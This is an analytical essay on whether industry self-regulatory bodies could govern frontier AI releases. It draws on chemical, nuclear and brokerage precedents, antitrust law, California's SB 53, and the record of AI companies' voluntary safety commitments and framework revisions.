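King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway, through shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used federal records to add up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry, and averaged the results for each company.

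The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same sectors. After joining, they cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it disappeared in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. But members did not improve faster in any of the tests.

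The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress even though its programme contributed nothing measurable. After 1990, progress sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest one interpretation more favourable to the programme, which is that it drew public attention to the companies that had stayed out.

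They explain the poor result by comparing membership to insurance. A company with a bad record could join, look like the other members, and show after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Frontier developers would have the same temptation. The developer with the weakest safeguards would gain most from claiming membership in a safety body, unless the body could refuse its models or expel the developer.

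Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members' security programmes now needed outside verification. The association then also required outside certification of members' management systems. King's later essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), cites a federal report that credits his research with helping the programme achieve its promise. King has an obvious interest in that view, and a certificate shows that a company has a management system, not that it pollutes less. The effect of certification on emissions is much less clear than the failure of the earlier version.

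The essay also concludes that successful schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance. INPO fits this description well, though its inspectors come from within the industry.

### FINRA and the brokers who cannot leave

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis wants an AI body to resemble, can put a broker out of business by expelling it, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the American public to be a member. INPO and Responsible Care lack this power.

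Members' fees pay for FINRA, but most of its governors come from outside the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court doubted that a private body could use the government's power to close a business without a government check. If Congress barred companies from selling models without an AI panel's approval, the panel's refusals would probably need similar review. That would take time and bring back some of the political pressure that supporters of a private panel want to avoid.

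FINRA's critics think it uses its powers too timidly. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA's largest penalty gives his claim some support. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $13 million, which together came to less than 4% of the company's revenue that year. The following year FINRA revised its guidelines to allow higher fines for larger firms.

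Another complaint is that FINRA designated no high-risk brokerages as "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers who came from expelled firms.

FINRA argued that the rule would push risky firms to change before they received the label. A firm that meets the numerical criteria can dispute the finding or, one time only, avoid the label by dismissing some of its brokers. An empty list, like an unused veto, might therefore mean that the threat worked. SLCG's public data could not show what firms did in private after FINRA contacted them, and SLCG earns money from people who sue brokers. But FINRA could settle much of the argument by publishing how many firms it had contacted and what they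 did next.

The table compares the three schemes.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Legally yes, but it would struggle to get insurance | Yes | No, if it trades with the public |
| Who checks members? | Teams that include staff from other plants | Members themselves | FINRA's own examiners |
| Main penalty | A poor rating, known to other chief executives and the insurer | Embarrassment; expulsion on paper | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
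| Public authority behind it | NRC, which can shut a plant | None behind the code itself | SEC, which approves rules and reviews penalties |
| Measured result | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, with several possible causes | Members improved no faster than non-members | No comparison group; disputed record on large firms |

The three industries pose different dangers, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered most. The comparison does cast doubt on any AI scheme that copies INPO's peer review but has no equivalent of the NRC and the insurer.

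### When a joint refusal breaks antitrust law

Competing developers who agree not to sell certain models may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says a joint pause in AI development could fall into this category.

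Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more generously, because most of the victims would not be customers. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise against taking the risk.

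The legal risk depends on how developers structure a pause. It is greatest if they promise one another to stop, whereas if each decides for itself whether to delay, there is no agreement to challenge. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor fall in between. Felstead finds this arrangement more defensible, but still risky where one company's failed test obliges its rivals to pause. He also points out that the monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

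A company panel mostly avoids the problem, since it involves only one competitor. An industry-wide panel can reduce it by judging each model separately, so that refusing one developer's model never delays another's. It should also keep launch dates and product plans from rivals, because *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats information sharing between laboratories as a separate antitrust concern.

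Punishing a company may also break antitrust law. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private wires to its member firms for prices and trades. In 1959 the exchange told its members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott. The court accepted that the exchange's duty under securities law to regulate its members could sometimes justify actions against outsiders that would otherwise break antitrust law, but it ruled that this duty did not justify cutting Silver off without notice, reasons or a hearing. It also noted that the SEC had no power to review such actions, which left antitrust law as the only check.

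In 1985 the court limited the lesson, ruling that a group that expels a member without a hearing does not automatically break the law unless it controls something companies need to compete. An AI panel might have that control if insurers, cloud providers or large customers all required a pass from it. The more its refusals hurt developers, the more careful it would have to be to give them notice, reasons and a chance to answer.

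### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. On 18 September four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a proposed class action in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable.

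The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The concession is sensible because antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, and executives can all call for a slowdown without agreeing to one. A signed agreement to obey a joint panel would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

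The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would protect some agreements of this kind. Companies could agree to delay or limit a model's release if their only purpose was to reduce security risks listed in the bill, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. They would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they meant to reduce and how far the restriction went, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

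The bill fits a one-off pause better than a permanent panel. It requires a notice that describes a specific risk, but developers that join a panel promise to obey refusals before anyone knows the reasons for them, so they might have to file a new notice for every refusal. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders would learn about a refusal only if the panel or the developer announced it. The bill also does not clearly protect a group that punishes a non-member, for instance by persuading cloud companies not to serve it.

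*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill of this sort on the grounds that antitrust law should not deter legitimate security work. There is some evidence that it does. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust fears may rule out such work on unreleased models. The companies could equally have limited the tests to protect trade secrets, and an antitrust exemption would not remove that concern.

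Gold (2026) revealed in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' wider request. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar view in the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are usually critics of the administration, also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

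In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about joint slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that advice from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could work under existing law. But one respondent, citing the engineers' case, objected that agencies should not trade off competition against safety at all.

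A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate, according to ProMarket. In February 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room under existing law than the debate suggests.

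That is probably enough for a panel that writes common tests and publishes its opinions. It is a weaker basis for binding refusals, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only a statute could give developers that protection. Felstead notes that a law requiring them to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring.

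### How California's law can enforce a promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which makes their promises enforceable without the state writing the safety rules itself. If a developer's framework promised not to deploy a model without a pass from the panel, deploying one without it would break state law, and the attorney general could sue. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about their compliance.

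The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, less than the $3 million a week that waiting costs the developer in the example above. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could delete the promise shortly before a launch. To give panels real force, a legislature could raise the penalty and forbid changes that affect a model already under review.

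Because the law punishes broken promises but not vague ones, a developer that writes "we will obey the panel" takes a legal risk, while one that writes "we may consult outside experts" takes almost none. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). The state must also decide which companies the law should cover and how to sort the incident reports it receives.

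Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as having two steps, which give their paper its title. The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what developers say. The study finds the second step unfinished and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents. A panel could do some of the missing verification. The study's contributors know the subject from government and industry, since one has moved to the state's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

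New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so a promise to a panel could become enforceable in several states. The antitrust question remains open, because SB 53 only holds each developer to its own framework. A state can shield private rule-makers from federal antitrust law only if it clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises them.

### Developers outside the scheme

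A panel can't use a contract or the threat of expulsion to bind a company that never joined. Outsiders may even gain from the scheme, since a panel that made the public trust AI more would help every developer. Nash observes in a study of environmental codes that firms can enjoy much of what a trade association achieves without joining. Responsible Care covered about a third of American chemical plants. The biggest and best-known companies joined more readily, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. A little-known start-up would have less reason to submit to an AI panel, and some large companies may stay out too. Meta and Nvidia have reportedly opposed the latest plan for an industry body.

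Purchasing rules and insurance can affect developers who are not members. A hospital can require any supplier's model, American or foreign, to have passed review, and an insurer can refuse to cover a bank that uses an unreviewed model. These measures do not reach people who download a model and run it on their own machines, including criminals. Publicity may even help a developer who is not a member, since attackers can use a warning that a model is dangerously capable to decide which model to get.

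A government can compel any developer that needs access to customers in its country to comply, as the United States does with brokers. A Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away can spread its model worldwide without that access, and American law cannot stop people elsewhere from using it. The United States could ask American hosting sites to remove the files, but copies would remain.

The members would then have to wait while the danger came from someone else. A panel could respond by asking how much a refusal would reduce the risk. If an equally capable open model is already available, refusing a member's well-guarded version may protect almost nobody. This argument is fair, but a developer could use it whenever a rival was close, so the panel should demand test results for the rival's model before accepting it. A refusal does the most good when the member's model is well ahead of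 any outsider's, because the delay gives hospitals, software companies and governments time to fix their weaknesses before outsiders catch up.

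## Checking what AI companies' voluntary schemes have delivered

A panel would need fewer penalties if AI companies kept their promises without them. The companies have made enough voluntary promises since 2023 to check whether they do. They have mostly kept promises to publish or join something, but have often weakened or dropped promises that might have required them to stop. No AI scheme has yet given an outside panel established power over releases, so this record is only indirect evidence of how developers would treat such a panel.

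### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House on eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them to find dangers. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and pictures, report what their models can do, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

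The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a model slightly weaker than the best one available. The September text instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. The White House set up no way of monitoring either group of companies, and so far it has not set one up for its September 2026 accord.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. They then answered each question for all 16 companies, using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

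Two of the researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is only moderately good. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for red-teaming, the commitment closest to a release decision, was only 35%, and six companies had published nothing that counted towards that score.

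The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, though the study also gives this figure as 22.9%. The two differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has full marks in the score tables but is also listed among the 11 companies that scored zero. Both figures are low, but some signatories barely develop their own models and so had few weights to protect.

### What a score based on public documents can miss

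A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate document, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, since this would help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of poor security. It is better evidence of poor disclosure, because for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it.

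The scores can also be too generous. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that don't generate audio or images got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

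Some companies had rated their own compliance more generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its rewards for finding security flaws towards the commitments, but had not said that the rewards covered flaws in its AI systems.

A company could also have scored 100% without refusing to release a model. One question covered whether the company reported the adversarial testing behind its deployment decisions, but none covered what it had done when a model failed.

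### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

The Forum selects its members for good behaviour, so their scores in the study are weak evidence that joining an industry body makes companies behave better. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a track record of safety, shown through documentation, review processes and research, among the conditions of membership. A company that met this condition would probably have scored well in the study before it joined. The members are also among the largest developers, so they have staff to write safety documents, and their models attract enough scrutiny to make those documents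 worth writing.

Membership also raised scores directly. One question in the study was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and most companies that got credit for this qualified through the Frontier Model Forum. But this explains little of the gap, which would shrink only from about 34 points to 32 without that question.

Scores from before and after a company joined would be better evidence. Amazon and Meta would have made a good test, since they joined later than the others, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. Both got 67%, the lowest score among the members. This may be because they had less time to benefit from membership, or because the four founders cared more about safety from the beginning.

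The same problem affects the commitments as a whole. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models without promising the White House anything.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, many of which had also joined the earlier scheme, made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*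 (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

Ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft until August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most seven of the frameworks can have resulted from the promise.

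The other six missed the deadline. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither covered severe risks as the promise required. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, published nothing.

None of the six appears to have published a framework since. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, including those of two companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia, and the same 12 in December. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found only 12 developers with a published framework in September 2026. A company might have given a framework privately to the European Union's AI Office, which receives them under a code of practice, but the companies had promised at Seoul to publish them.

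Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the promise either. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded the 16 companies just after the deadline, found that ten had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The parts missing from companies' frameworks were often the important ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what each framework contained in December 2025. Only six of the original 16 signatories had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but no conditions for halting development. Cohere had neither thresholds nor halting conditions.

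### How independent reviewers rate the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

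These scores are very low partly because the standard is so high. AI developers have had only a few years to work out their methods, while nuclear operators have had decades. But the companies could do much better. One that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Some of the results are directly relevant to expert panels. Ten of the 12 companies got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead. Seven got zero for internal audit. None of the 12 got any marks for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a proper management committee for AI risk, and it promised an annual external audit of whether it followed its framework. Few people would name G42 among the leading developers, so a company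 does not need to be at the frontier to adopt good practice.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, but companies may do more or less than they write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct as well. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, and organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

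No company got more than a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The scores are more informative than the letter grades, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C even though OpenAI was close to a C+ and Google DeepMind was close to a C-.

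The Future of Life Institute gave AI companies grades from B- to F for their safety frameworks. Its reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Several of the seven have also campaigned publicly about the risks of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the index that companies were planning to release their new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is too sweeping, at least as a prediction about every model, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months later. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are remote would probably grade the companies less harshly.

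Anthropic ranked first in assessments by the Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, and second in the study of the White House commitments. All four depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a lot, so they are not four independent confirmations that it behaves best.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

The Forum's three tasks are to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies share information about risks. It has never been responsible for deciding on releases, so it would be unfair to fault it for never having refused one. The Forum also doesn't prove that rivals can run a joint release panel, because they have never asked it to do anything that would stop one of them from releasing a model.

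The Frontier Model Forum's most regular product is advice. Its *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as capability tests, biological risks and the security of AI agents. A panel could use much of this material. A May 2025 brief, for example, describes an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Companies decide for themselves whether to follow the advice.

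The Forum has also helped to fund research. With several charities, its founding members supported the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether models can help solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test, as can the companies, so it clearly benefits people outside the industry.

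In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about dangerous capabilities, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and flaws such as jailbreaks. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The update gave no numbers and described no case in which a warning had prevented harm. Much of this secrecy is sensible, since publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, but the Forum could safely say how many warnings its members exchange each year and how quickly they act on them.

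Sharing a jailbreak helps every member and is little burden to the sender, so members can agree to it much more easily than to delaying a release. The Forum is also small. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, a small fraction of what donors committed to METR in six months of 2026. If a full review of one model cost $2 million, as in the earlier example, that revenue would have paid for only one.

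It also lacks the independence of a panel. Its board has one seat for each of the six member companies, and all six seats are held by company executives, most of them in policy jobs.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry.

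In an invented example, companies A and B each block 90% of dangerous requests. Company C, with 2% of all users, releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. A and B then relax their safeguards until they block 55%, and both can truthfully say they are still safer than C. If malicious users are spread across the three companies in the same proportions as other users, the share of dangerous requests that succeed rises from about 11% to about 45%.

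But people with bad intentions may choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If all of them have already moved to C, half of their requests succeed whether or not A and B relax their safeguards. In that case, the strict safeguards only inconvenience honest users, such as security researchers whose questions look suspicious.

The clause is dangerous unless most attackers have switched to the weaker model. OpenAI's version allows for this, but the company itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, while it is losing customers to the rival. A panel could make that judgment instead and ask for evidence that attackers had switched.

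The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, with some citing competitors. These four were among the six Seoul signatories whose frameworks had contained thresholds and both halting conditions. Axios observes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

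### Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment

The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In a later version, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

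Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's earlier promises to act alone had become partly recommendations to the whole industry and partly conditional on what its competitors did.

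Anthropic gave two reasons, "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also presented the new policy as an improvement, saying in its announcement that it had learned a great deal from two years of using the old one and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The regular risk reports and outside reviews that came with version 3.0 support this claim.

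Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Others now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked the company to restore the pledge.

The competition argument is strong. Anthropic had promised to accept roughly the position of the company that waits alone in the two-company release game, and admitting that it would not do so is more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold when rivals pressed ahead. Customers, employees and governments had more than two years to rely on it, and the company could still withdraw it without their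 consent.

Anthropic remained cautious after dropping the pledge, withholding its Mythos model from general release six weeks later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, acknowledges that several laboratories have delayed or restricted models because of their own tests. Its main criticism is that the laboratories alone define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments. The Mythos decision fits both points, because Anthropic held the model back but no longer had a promise to pause that could have obliged it to do so.

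The policy also kept changing. In March, Anthropic strengthened it by publishing wider channels for staff to report possible violations. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. A panel applying it would have had to work with five versions in less than five months.

### Changes that readers would miss

Anthropic announced its rewrite, but developers can also change their frameworks without clearly saying so. To find out how often this happens, Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and compared each change with the developer's own account of the new version. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

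Developers' accounts did not clearly disclose 64% of the material changes, meaning those that altered what the company had to do. The figure falls to 30% if vaguely mentioned changes are counted as disclosed. Developers were also less open about weakened commitments, failing to disclose 70% of them clearly, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who also designed the rules, reviewed about a third of the results. No one else coded the changes independently. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as weaker, which raises the share counted as weaker. However, Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes from "undisclosed" to "partly disclosed", so they did not make the findings more dramatic.

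Developers differ a good deal in how they report changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every change in wording since version 2.2. Zhu traced only one of these marked-up revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Readers of the company's summaries alone would have missed or only partly understood two of them.

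California's law requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu points out that a company can explain why it revised a document without listing what it revised. A marked-up copy showing the revisions takes almost no effort to produce, so a panel could require one before it considers any change to a framework.

The table summarises the main schemes.

| Scheme | Promise | Evidence of delivery | Evidence of failure | What outsiders cannot know |
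|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect their weights, and share and publish information about risks | An average score of 53%, with OpenAI at 83% | Averages of 35% for red-teaming and 17% or 23% for protecting weights | What companies did without publishing it, and what they would have done anyway |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework by February 2025, and stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below its thresholds | 10 of 16 signatories published one by March 2025, including xAI's draft | 6 of 16 published no adequate framework; only 6 had thresholds and both halting conditions in December 2025 | How often a threshold has changed a decision |
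| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Identify good practices, support research and share information, with no role in releases | 18 briefs, 5 technical reports, grants from a shared fund and an agreement on sharing information | No published measure of whether the sharing works | Which warnings members exchanged, and whether they prevented harm |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | More than two years in force; risk reports and outside reviews after its removal | Dropped in February 2026, with competition as one reason | Whether the old rule would have forced a pause |

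## Assessing the industry-wide body planned in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which scored highest on the White House commitments of 2023, are planning an industry-wide body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is the closest thing yet to a shared release panel, but no power over releases has been announced. In September 2026, the month the plan became public, the same three companies and three others signed an accord with President Trump under which each will hire an outside auditor. The Authority would reportedly certify auditors, so the two schemes may come to depend on each other.

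### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish an industry-wide body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

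The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. It could also look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

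The scheme would become stricter in stages. Review would be voluntary at first, so the body would only be giving advice. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the American market. A required pass is the strongest form of delegation. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to make a pass compulsory. Developers who opposed the requirement could delay it by continuing to find faults in the tests.

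He expects companies to value the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". That may be enough incentive while review is voluntary. If a pass were required, a 30-day wait would cost the developer of an otherwise ready model about $13 million, at the $3 million a week used in earlier examples. Some developers might then prefer a model that scored just below the threshold, and could train it to do so. The body would therefore have to examine a few models below the threshold as well.

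Hassabis foresees the related problem that developers may train their models to do well on tests they know. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write its own tests and keep them secret. But it would consult the developers when developing the first tests, and the success of those tests would justify requiring models to pass.

### How the plan lost its federal oversight

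Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body among themselves even before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group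 Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

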